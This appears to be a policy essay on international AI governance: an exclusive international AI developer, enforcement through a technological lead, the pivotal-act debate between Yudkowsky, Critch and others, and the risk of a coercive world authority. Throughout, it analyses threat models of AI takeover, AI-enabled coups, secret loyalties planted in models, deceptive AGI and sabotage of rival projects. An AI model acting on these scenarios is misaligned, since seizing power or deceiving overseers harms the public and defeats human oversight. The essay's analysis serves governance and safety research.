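The most familiar arrangement would copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep advanced AI, stop it from spreading and agree on norms for using it, while other countries received some of the economic benefits. Tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country. Great powers would also accept this arrangement more readily because it preserves their advantages. But it does little to restrain the powers that keep the technology, and they will go on racing if each still gains by taking risks to get ahead of the others.

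Verified limits on development would address that race, since they would bind the great powers too. Emery-Xu and colleagues searched arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case in which major powers gave up developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They exclude the ban on biological weapons on the grounds that the signatories considered nuclear weapons a better substitute. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles under inspection, but they kept substitutes that could reach the same targets.

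A cap on development could also increase the danger by keeping competitors at the same level. Several countries would then wait just below the limit, each close enough to a breakthrough to be tempted to cheat. Under a monopoly, the nearest rival would be far behind.

This leads Emery-Xu and colleagues to reconsider "International Monopoly", in which one international body controls the most advanced AI. They take the idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946. Its American authors unanimously concluded that inspections alone could not make the world safe from nuclear weapons, and they wanted an international authority to control the whole supply of uranium and thorium, starting with the mines. An AI monopoly might control the supply of advanced chips instead. Inspectors would not need to work out whether each large training run was legal, because no one else should have enough chips for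 one.

An exclusive international developer might deter rivals through "an unassailable technological lead" rather than coercion. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could happen because training advanced AI is expensive while each use is cheap, which favours whoever already has the most customers and money. AI might also produce discoveries that help its owner build better AI. As the gap widened, a violator would need longer to catch up, so the developer would have more time to detect the violation, even with imperfect inspectors. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might give up trying to compete.

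Emery-Xu and colleagues have serious doubts about the idea. The body might seize power, or a group of states might capture it, and countries in the Global South would have good reason to distrust it. If even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a lead at the frontier would not remove the need for verification. Their complaint that verified limits have no precedent also applies to a monopoly, since the Acheson–Lilienthal plan failed. They conclude that a non-proliferation agreement is the most feasible of the three, but that it is too early to know which would work best. They still prefer a monopoly that states design together to one that a single state or company acquires by getting there first.

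### Five ways a lead could enforce the mandate

People who speak of enforcement by superior AI may mean quite different things, and most of them do not appear in these proposals.

| Use of the lead | What the AI must be able to do | Coercive? | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a rival's effort pointless | Stay so far ahead that the rival expects never to catch up | No | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
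| Withdrawing benefits | Provide things that states want and cannot get elsewhere | Yes, economically | Forethought |
| Improving detection | Find hidden projects in satellite images, electricity data and trade records | No, but intrusive | None of these authors; an inference |
| Defending against a rival's AI | Repair software and counter other attacks faster than the rival can mount them | No | None of these authors as enforcement; an inference |
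| Disabling a rival's project | Break into, corrupt or destroy well-guarded systems | Yes | None of these authors as a mandate |

A lead makes a rival's effort pointless only if the rival mainly wants to win. Suppose Ruritania's leaders value world leadership in AI at 100, and a secret project would cost them 25 in money and lost trade. If they think they have a 40 per cent chance of winning, the project is worth 40 to them and they start it. If the international developer's lead cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the project is worth 5 and they don't. But a second-best system could still help them run an army or monitor their citizens without needing permission from anyone outside the country. If they value those uses at 25, the project is worth 30 and they go ahead.

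Nuclear history suggests this is a real problem. Britain, France and China all built nuclear weapons after the United States, even though they had no early prospect of matching its arsenal, because a small arsenal could still deter an attack. A lead would do more to discourage a company that wanted to sell the best product than a government that feared dependence on foreigners.

Withdrawing benefits could work faster than ordinary sanctions. If Ruritania's hospitals and banks used the organisation's AI over the internet, the organisation could cut them off within minutes of a vote. To be able to do this, it would have to keep the models on its own computers, because it could not take back a model that Ruritania had downloaded. It also could not take back a medicine that Ruritania already knew how to make. The threat would be weaker if Ruritania's own AI was good enough for most purposes.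 The more a country relied on the organisation, the more reason it would have to build an alternative before a dispute began.

Better detection would help any of these designs. An AI system that could compare millions of shipping records with satellite images might find Ruritania's data centre before the fifth week. But the body would be asking governments to trust a finding from a system that only the body could fully examine, so inspectors would still need to produce evidence that Ruritania's allies could check.

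Defence could protect people even after Ruritania had finished its system. The body's AI might find and repair flaws in software around the world, or help scientists recognise a new pathogen. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, expect AI to help with defence but see no guarantee that it will keep pace with attacks. Defenders would also have to install their systems almost everywhere, because an attacker needs only one gap. If only member states received the protection, outsiders might fear that members were preparing to attack without risk to themselves.

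Disabling a rival's project is the only one of the five that could stop a government determined to go ahead regardless of the consequences. It is close to what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, a decisive action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to stop others through "sabotage, persuasion or force". They present this as a speculative prediction about power, not as a duty they recommend for an international body. They also want the project to give other countries credible assurances about their sovereignty.

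Intelsat for AGI hints at the same threat. Members promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, so a country that loses its standing also loses the protection of that promise. But the only penalty MacAskill names is exclusion from AI-related trade, and he does not say that members may attack such a country. Emery-Xu and colleagues hope that an international monopoly would lack the physical means to dominate the world. That is less reassuring if its AI could shut down a foreign data centre through a network.

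### If the developer loses control of its own AI

The case for a verifier rests largely on the fear that an exclusive developer would lose control of its own AI. Critics can add that if AI above the treaty's limit is too dangerous for anyone else to build, it seems too dangerous for the developer as well. Other countries will ask why they aren't allowed to build it if the developer can do so safely.

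Defenders can answer that the danger depends partly on how many developers there are and how fast they work. Suppose five competing developers each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A single developer with the same habits would face a 5 per cent chance, and perhaps less if it took more time. But the risks may not be independent. If everyone uses a training method with the same hidden flaw, the first developer to go far enough will run into it, and a monopoly helps only if it uses the extra time to find a better method.

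The laboratory can also have rules that make it stop, such as MAGIC's requirement of proven safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for a Canadian research institute, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, propose another rule, based on sorting AI into four tiers of risk. Only a joint international laboratory could build AI in the third tier, where the risk is tolerable as long as nobody is racing. No one, including the laboratory, could build AI in the fourth tier until safeguards improved. This answers the critics' dilemma, provided somebody can tell the third tier from the fourth. As a reference point for acceptable risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear power stations, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core must typically stay below one in 10,000 a year. They admit that methods for measuring AI risk are still at an early stage.

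Rules like these protect people from the laboratory, but they also make its lead less useful for enforcement. If the laboratory stops because the next system would be too dangerous, a violator that continues can catch up. The lead is therefore least dependable when AI is hardest to control, which is also when stopping violators matters most. Cass-Beggs and colleagues instead propose a separate agency that recommends enforcement measures to member states.

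MacAskill, by contrast, accepts that much larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, because he wants its developers to be able to stop and start when it arrives. This would be worthwhile if the project did stop. But its members would have to agree to stop after spending enormous sums, just when continuing looked most rewarding, and the larger runs would have left them less time to prepare.

### If China stays outside

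China might see a monopoly run by the United States and its allies as a plan for permanent American dominance. MacAskill assumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder, and he lists racing and conflict among the possible harms of excluding it. He and Hadshar also warn that excluded countries might steal the project's AI models, attack its data centres, or neglect safety to catch up.

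MacAskill tries to reduce the danger by encouraging China to join later. Partly for that reason, his plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in making chips. Even if China did not join, it could remain in good standing and receive the benefits. Another suggestion in Forethought's series is that an international project restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. China would then have less to lose by staying within the rules. MacAskill is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones.

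These offers might satisfy a government that mainly wanted prosperity. They would do less to ease a fear of domination, because the promise to respect China's sovereignty would come from an organisation in which the United States held most of the votes. Hausenloy and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining that the United States and China might champion MAGIC together, perhaps with a laboratory in Singapore. But if the two rivals agreed at the outset, much of the problem that the lead was supposed to solve would already be solved.

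Timing makes the objection stronger. An unassailable lead might persuade China to stop competing, but it would take time to build. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders would see that they were losing their chance to catch up and might soon be unable to resist the project's decisions. They would then have their strongest reasons to spend more, steal models or threaten the data centres, and the project would not yet be far enough ahead to make these efforts pointless.

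## The pivotal-act argument and an international body

None of the proposals for an exclusive developer includes using its AI to disable rival projects. But AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether the first developer of safe AGI should do this, usually with a private company in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that somebody would have to. He now campaigns for a treaty that states would enforce.

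### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky introduced the term, and at first called any event "pivotal" if it would still make a large difference a billion years later. That included an AI wiping out humanity. This confused people, who mostly wanted a word for ways to save the world. In November 2021 he agreed to a narrower definition that matched how researchers already used the term. "Pivotal act" now means a good action that settles the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically improves the odds.

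Yudkowsky set the bar high on purpose because he feared that researchers would otherwise stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Curing cancer would not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Raising the chance of a good future from 10 to 90 per cent would qualify, but raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would not, even though it would be valuable.

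A pivotal act need not involve force. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI builds equipment that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do about 27 years of AI safety work every day. But most people use the term for something more aggressive, in which one developer uses its AI to shut down every other AGI project, and this is the meaning that matters for enforcement.

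A pivotal act's effect also has to last. Yudkowsky does not count a nuclear strike on every chip factory as pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation, and by then better algorithms might run on the old chips. He would count destroying every large group of AI chips and preventing anyone from assembling another, since that would halt AGI development until someone chose to lift the restriction.

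### From one safe AI to stopping all the others

The argument for using AI this way has three steps:

1. An AGI that its developers cannot control could kill everyone, wherever they build it.
2. If the first developer makes a safe AGI but leaves other projects running, one of them will eventually make an unsafe one. The first developer's success has only delayed the disaster.
3. So the first developer should use its AI to stop the rest.

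Yudkowsky expects the delay to be short. He thinks that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five more will be able to. A developer that builds something harmless and declares victory has therefore achieved little. (A sponge is harmless too, he points out.)

The conclusion needs another premise, because police or a treaty might stop further AGI projects instead. *On AGI Ruin*, a summary of Yudkowsky's views, says that every known act that would stop them requires a powerful AGI. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the first two steps and reach a different conclusion. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment*, for example, accepts that a safe AGI would leave many unsafe developers at work, but concludes that governments will need to regulate them unless somebody carries out a pivotal act.

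### Too weak to work or too strong to be safe

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, lists many reasons to expect disaster. One is that no pivotal act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. His usual example of a strong act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a developer would need. The AI would have to design microscopic machines, release them and have them find chips worldwide without harming anything else. An AI that could do this could also kill everyone, so people would be safe only if its builders had got its goals right. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition, compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain its safeguards.

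At the weak end, a developer might have an AI post well-informed arguments on social media. That would be safe, but it would not stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.

The developer also couldn't rehearse a strong act such as burning the world's chips, because people would notice the many failed attempts. It would have to train its AI on safer and cheaper tasks, then hope that the AI's good behaviour carried over to a far more dangerous one, where a failure might kill everyone.

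An exclusive developer set up by a hundred governments would face the same choice as any other developer, between an AI too limited to disable Ruritania's project and one that could act against its owners. The treaty might give the developer's engineers more time, but they would still have to work out how to make the AI safe.

The dilemma has a third condition, which is that people cannot already carry out the act without advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that they can't, because the other developers are about as strong as they are and don't want to be stopped. That is true of one company facing several others. But a coalition of great powers is much stronger than a company or a small state, and can withhold chips, cut the power or bomb the building with means it already has. A treaty body backed by such a coalition might need only modest help from AI, such as finding hidden data centres. The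 dilemma still applies when the violator is a great power.

Yudkowsky argues that no safe and sufficient act exists, partly because people have looked for one and failed. He also argues that preventing everyone on Earth from building something must take great power, which is plausible if they have the chips and want to use them. The task would be smaller if a treaty had already removed most of the chips. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to make chip-eating machines, and its owners would have to fall back on methods such as hacking rival projects.

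### Critch's case against planning such an act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised the plan before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He imagined a developer that intended to shut down its competitors by hacking their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running media campaigns to get them closed by law, or threatening to do any of these. He accepted the first two steps of the argument and rejected the third.

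Critch's first objection is that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it. Other institutions would not want to work with a developer that had this intention. The developer would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and as the team grew, its members would start to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the developer down. Rivals would hear about the plan from employees who changed jobs, fear for their safety, and take more risks to build a powerful system first. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the company's chief executive should worry too, because staff who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and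 turn an AI against their employer.

His second objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow. Other projects may need stopping, but the company with the best AI need not be the one to stop them. Before it reaches AGI, the company will probably develop other abilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible or harmless. It can show these abilities to those outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

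Critch does not oppose all means of shutting projects down by force. He separates two ideas:

- **Idea A:** humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely.
- **Idea B:** the teams that develop AGI should be the ones planning to build those weapons.

He supports the first, partly because a device that disables only hardware is better than a bomb. He rejects the second because the AGI directing the attack might be deceiving its owners, and because the plan itself spreads fear and encourages racing.

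In the sequel, Critch describes how humanity could make a decisive change without one actor imposing it. States and companies might each carry out part of what he calls a "pivotal process". Some would make the internet far more secure, some would design devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, and some would install those devices in their own territory to shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Critch admits that getting a result from many actors is usually harder than getting it from one, and he does not predict success. He still thinks this route is safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and more practical, because nobody would keep alarming others with a plan to transform the world alone.

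### Dangerous viruses, and the day after

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, even though they had plenty of ideas for rules and had seen what the research could do. He argued that this should have been easier than regulating AI, because everyone knows what a plague is and nobody expects to make a fortune from making viruses worse. He therefore doubted that a demonstration of frightening AI would persuade governments to act together.

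Wentworth also objected that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without showing that they were worse than the problems of getting every major government to cooperate. Wentworth thought that acting alone was many times more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the harm done by years of preparing for it. Wentworth is right that a list of problems doesn't settle which plan has better odds, but he gave no calculation for his own estimate. About a year later, Wentworth partly conceded because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still did not expect a ban.

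The writer Scott Alexander took a position between the two. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act was probably a bad idea. But he thought that a responsible team should carry one out if it had an AI that could, and that responsible teams need not race each other if each would be content for another to act. Teams can avoid a race this way only if they trust each other's intentions and technical judgement, and governments in an arms race lack that trust.

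Another participant asked what a company would do after destroying the world's AI chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy, rebuild the factories, and keep racing with more hostility than before. To prevent that, the company would need an AI that could defeat the governments' armed forces, and it would then have to govern, or control the people who did. An AI that could do all this safely seems almost as hard to build as one that people could trust with everything, so the plan loses its main attraction, which was that a limited AI might be enough.

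Yudkowsky raised the same objection to Critch's alternative. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning chips to be frank about how frightening any such plan is, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. These questions apply to treaties too, since whoever stops AI projects around the world has to keep doing it and so becomes a lasting authority.

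### If a treaty body were to act

Some of Critch's objections become much weaker if the company in his argument is replaced by an exclusive developer set up by treaty. Member governments would have authorised the body to act, so its engineers would be carrying out a public duty. They would not need to be willing to break the law, and colleagues who disagreed could take the matter to a board or a court.

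A treaty body could also be more open than a company, which has to hide such a plan from the police and its competitors. The body could publish the conditions under which it would act, as MIRI's draft treaties do for states. It would still have to keep its methods secret, because Ruritania could fix any weakness the body announced. Ruritania would then know that an attack was possible, but not whether the body's AI was already inside its networks.

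A body with a long lead would be under less pressure to act too soon, but the pressure would return with each serious violation. If inspectors reported that Ruritania's run was seven weeks from completion, the staff would have seven weeks to decide whether their AI was safe enough to use.

Fear and racing would diminish among members because they would have votes and a share of the benefits. Both might grow among countries outside the treaty, since a plan to sabotage other projects would give China another reason to resist an American-led monopoly. A government can arrest the people behind such a plan if they work for a company, but not if they work for an international body that great powers protect. Critch's warning about racing therefore applies to a partial coalition at least as strongly as to a company.

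The danger that the AI itself is deceptive or has the wrong goals does not change at all when governments sign a treaty.

Critch's point that the conclusion doesn't follow is stronger when the developer is an international body. He wanted the company to persuade outsiders to help, but an exclusive international developer could exist only if governments had already been persuaded. Governments willing to enforce a monopoly can use customs officers, banks and armies, so it is less clear why an AI should do the job. The best answer is that some violators, above all a nuclear power, are too dangerous for states to confront by ordinary means.

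Suppose, for illustration, that the major governments have a 10 per cent chance of reaching an agreement and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of being able to enforce it by ordinary means. A halt enforced by states then has a 5 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that a developer has a 20 per cent chance of building an AI strong enough to stop all rivals and keeping it under control. An exclusive developer that enforces the agreement with its AI needs both the agreement and the controllable AI, so its chance of success is 2 per cent. It does better than the state-enforced halt only if the time gained through the agreement raises the 20 per cent chance above 50 per cent.

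A company acting alone would have a 20 per cent chance on the same assumptions, before counting resistance from governments, which is roughly Wentworth's point. But if governments fail to agree, the world is no worse off than before, whereas everyone may die if the company loses control of an AI that strong.

### Who should hold the off switch

An exclusive developer partly fits both of Critch's ideas. It would act for a wider public, like the states in Idea A, and build AGI, like the companies in Idea B. Which idea it resembles more depends on who holds the means of stopping other projects, and whether those means rely on its AI.

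If member states keep the pulse devices, the power to cut off chips and the final decision, the arrangement falls under Idea A, and the international laboratory does not enforce the agreement itself. Its inspectors might use AI to analyse satellite images, but people could check the results before anyone acted. If the body uses its own most advanced AI to break into Ruritania's data centre, that is Idea B carried out under a treaty. The same organisation would develop the AI, judge whether it was safe and decide when to use it against others, so both of Critch's reasons for rejecting the idea would apply.

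Critch's position is therefore compatible only with milder forms of enforcement through a lead. The developer can make a rival's effort pointless or withdraw benefits from the rival without attacking its hardware, but disabling the rival's project would involve such an attack. A treaty could assign that task to a separate agency with simpler tools, but enforcement would then no longer rely on the developer's lead.

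### Whether a state-enforced halt is a pivotal act

A worldwide halt might save humanity as surely as an AI that burned every chip. Wentworth was willing to call joint action by governments a "multilateral" pivotal act. Yudkowsky was more cautious, and his original list of examples counted a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

His test of duration explains the hesitation. Like the strike on the chip factories, a treaty that collapsed after ten years would be a costly pause before the race resumed. To count as pivotal, it would have to hold until people had made AI safe, or for a fixed number of years in which they could complete a plan. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have suggested one such plan, which is to enhance human intelligence and let the smarter people who result work out how to control AI.

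*AGI Ruin* is stricter still. Yudkowsky wrote that if powerful actors all held back together, this would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. MIRI's treaties limit research to try to meet that condition. Scher and colleagues warn that without these limits, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. At the rate of progress they cite, it could take less than three years before sixteen H100 chips, the number anyone may keep unmonitored, could do in a year what takes 10²⁵ operations today.

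*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. It suggests that governments may do better to steer AI development than to restrict it, starting with shared safety research, which could help even if only one country did it. In Yudkowsky's terms, such research would be useful but not pivotal, because a reckless developer could ignore the results.

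A state-enforced halt can therefore achieve the same result as a pivotal act if it covers algorithms, includes every capable state and lasts. It would be carried out more like Critch's pivotal process, with many governments each closing or monitoring the sites on their own territory. Those governments could reverse a mistake, whereas nobody could once machines had destroyed the world's chips. Most importantly, a halt doesn't require anyone to build the dangerous AI first.

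### How MIRI came to favour a treaty

MIRI's older view appears in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). MIRI argued that to reach a good future, humanity would need a long stable period in which to think, and that somebody would first have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which a new AGI project might kill everyone. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for one well-run project to build an AGI with only the abilities needed for a few scientific and engineering tasks, and use it to produce whatever technology would end the danger. The project would need strict security, trustworthy leaders and a large enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions.

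MIRI's version of the argument always left room for an international body, because the developer could be anything from a Silicon Valley start-up to a "large-scale multinational collaboration". *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. The argument was not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself.

By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. A year later, Yudkowsky saw no way out through hard work alone. He had also considered a developer working with a government, perhaps in an emergency pact between Singapore and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But he did not expect any of the leading companies' owners or home governments to knowingly support a pivotal act. Another participant doubted that a small country could keep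 such an AI once larger countries wanted it.

In 2023 MIRI changed course, and its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about researchers learning to control such AI in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further advances. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

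MIRI kept the first two steps of the pivotal-act argument. Scher and colleagues still write that anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, but they conclude that states must enforce a worldwide ban. MIRI had changed its judgement on whether a developer could make a strong enough AI safe, and on whether governments might act without such an AI. Its leaders still called their policy work very unlikely to succeed, and chose it because everything else looked worse. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, partly disagreed. She thought technical research would remain MIRI's greater strength, and expected little from regulation over the following one to three years.

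MIRI's leaders proposed that governments not ready for a moratorium should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. MIRI made this the focus of its governance research in 2025. The proposal is close to Critch's Idea A, which Yudkowsky dismissed in 2022 as obviously impossible in real life.

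## The danger of an international body with coercive power

An agency that can shut down dangerous AI projects can also shut down harmless ones, along with whatever else runs on the same chips. The strongest argument against letting an international body do this by itself is that a body whose AI could disable a foreign data centre would not need governments to agree. International bodies now depend on governments to enforce their decisions. If the Security Council made a foolish or corrupt decision to attack Ruritania, governments could refuse to send troops or pay for the operation. This dependence makes enforcement slow and unreliable, but it also means a bad order does no harm until governments agree to carry it out.

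A worldwide dictatorship would also be harder to correct than a national one. When a country falls under a dictator, its neighbours can shelter refugees, impose sanctions or wait for him to die. A worldwide authority would leave no country outside its control to do the same, and if it had far better AI than anyone else, people might never be able to remove it. A failure to enforce the treaty could be just as permanent if somebody then built an AI that killed everyone. The case against a coercive body is therefore most persuasive to someone who thinks states have a fair chance of enforcing the treaty themselves.

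### From the first AGI to a world government

In *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it.

The argument starts with control of the AI's instructions, which developers usually set out in a document called a constitution or model specification. The obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to approve the document, settle unclear cases and make any changes. The board would then control how the AGI and later systems behave, provided that developers can make an AGI follow instructions. MacAskill and Hadshar treat a takeover by the AI itself as a separate possibility.

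The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AGI soon produces superintelligence. How much power this brings depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. If the project runs short of chips or electricity, competitors have time to catch up. MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they claim only that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted.

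A project that got this far might have a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest, in examples they call speculative, that such a project could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. This step also requires that nobody stops the project in time.

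A multinational AI project is harder to restrain than a company or a single government. A government can monitor a company and take it over by force if it becomes too powerful. Foreign countries could threaten a single government with war, or withhold parts for making chips, until it shared its AI. A multinational project has more military power behind it, may include the whole chip supply chain, and has fewer potential opponents outside it.

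Those features would also make an exclusive developer's lead secure. If the body could disable a project in a small country but not one in China, it could not enforce the treaty against a great power. If it could disable any country's project, however hard that country resisted, it would be close to having a decisive strategic advantage and would be strong enough to rule its members.

MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively conclude that the danger is a reason to prefer a joint project among democracies to one run by a company or a single state, since each government could resist if another turned authoritarian. They would give authoritarian countries little formal power, and cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was still 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

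A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another edition of the essay, gives a simple model of why involving more countries reduces the risk. It assumes that any one democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do this, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, or 4 per cent for two countries and 0.16 per cent for four. The model treats the leaders as independent, but wars and political movements affect many countries at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis in which each leader has an 80 per cent chance of trying, the chance that all four do so in a crisis is about 2 per cent, more than ten times the model's figure. Several governments are still safer than one, provided that each can refuse.

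### Why a coup would need fewer people

People who seize power have always needed others to help them. In August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, key units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

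Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone who helps build an AI could give it a secret loyalty. Tests might miss this loyalty, and the AI might pass it on to the systems it helps design. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

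They are mainly concerned with heads of government, military officers and company executives, but the argument applies at least as strongly to an exclusive developer, since the treaty would give it sole access to the best AI. They suggest, as one remedy, letting several independent groups use the most capable systems, so that no group can surprise the rest. A treaty monopoly would instead concentrate access in one organization, unless it divided that access among its members.

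AI could weaken economic checks as well. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the possibility that human-level AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Governments that depend on taxes from workers have some reason to keep those workers productive and reasonably content, but an organisation that earned its income by renting out AI would have less reason to do so.

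### Four routes to abuse

The largest member could take the body over. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would hold most of the votes and host half the computing power. Forethought presents American control of daily business as an advantage, because the plan is more feasible and less bureaucratic if partners influence only a few decisions. But daily business could include hiring staff, guarding the buildings and holding the passwords. An American government could prepare a takeover for years before it broke any rule on which its partners had a real vote. In the 20 per cent model, *n* would be one for all of those preparations.

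Insiders could also act against every member government, including the host. A few engineers and managers would understand the AI better than the ministers supervising them, and could train it to follow their own orders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which draws on interviews with experts, suggests protections for a project run by the US government. These include a board of technical experts with legal power to block decisions, specialised auditors, a channel through which staff can dispute safety decisions anonymously, and a plan, written in advance, for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project. All of these depend on somebody noticing and objecting, which becomes less likely as AI systems take over the staff's work.

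The body's mandate could widen gradually, with a sensible reason each time. Intelsat for AGI can change its own training limit of 10²⁷ operations, and the United States could apparently make that change alone, because it is not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower the limit. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁷ today. If the limit fell to 10²⁵, Ruritania's run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which was legal at first, would become a violation. The body would then be policing sites with ten thousand chips, whereas it began by watching sites with a million.

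Finally, people could lose control of the body's AI. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an international project would continue even if its safety tests kept failing. They cite the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, and suggest that people tolerate about three delays before they go ahead despite their doubts. Two accidents are weak evidence for a general rule, but members who had spent a trillion dollars on a training run would feel similar pressure.

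An attempted coup would make this outcome more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Another commenter, on *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argued that a world government would leave humans in charge only if its AGI gave them tools to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself. That might protect people from the AGI, but it would not protect them from whoever held the tools.

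### Who could block an order against Ruritania

Forethought's plan contains safeguards against several of these dangers. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the eight other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include deploying a model, amending the treaty, enforcing the organisation's agreements and constraining what the AI's instructions may say. One suggested constraint would stop anyone from making the AI loyal to a single country or person.

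Suppose Ruritania trains a system above the limit and the United States wants the organisation's AI to disable the data centre. The penalty in the draft treaty is exclusion from AI-related trade, so members would first have to amend the treaty. This is a weak barrier, because the amendment needs the same two-thirds majority as the order to disable the data centre.

The draft does not settle exactly how to count two-thirds, and the result depends heavily on the method.

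| Counting rule | What the United States needs | Who else can block the order |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all equity | Another 14.7 percentage points | Any group with more than a third of the votes |
| Two-thirds of all equity, and six of the nine founders | Another 14.7 points and five other founders | Any four founders, or any group with more than a third of the votes |
| Two-thirds of the votes actually held, if companies own the 23 per cent | Nothing | Nobody |

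Under every rule, the United States can block the order by itself. If the total includes all equity and only the founders support the order, they have 67 per cent, just above the 66.7 per cent they need. New Zealand could then defeat the order by voting no, even though it holds less than 2 per cent. But if other countries buy shares and support the order, the United States can win even if the other eight founders, who hold 15 per cent, all oppose it. The summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

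The last row is the most worrying. Companies cannot vote, so if the total excluded available shares that were unsold or owned by companies, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, whether companies had bought all of those shares or nobody had bought any. The United States alone could order the attack, amend the treaty and rewrite the limits on the AI's instructions. Either counting all equity, whether or not it carries a vote, or writing the founders' condition into the treaty would prevent this.

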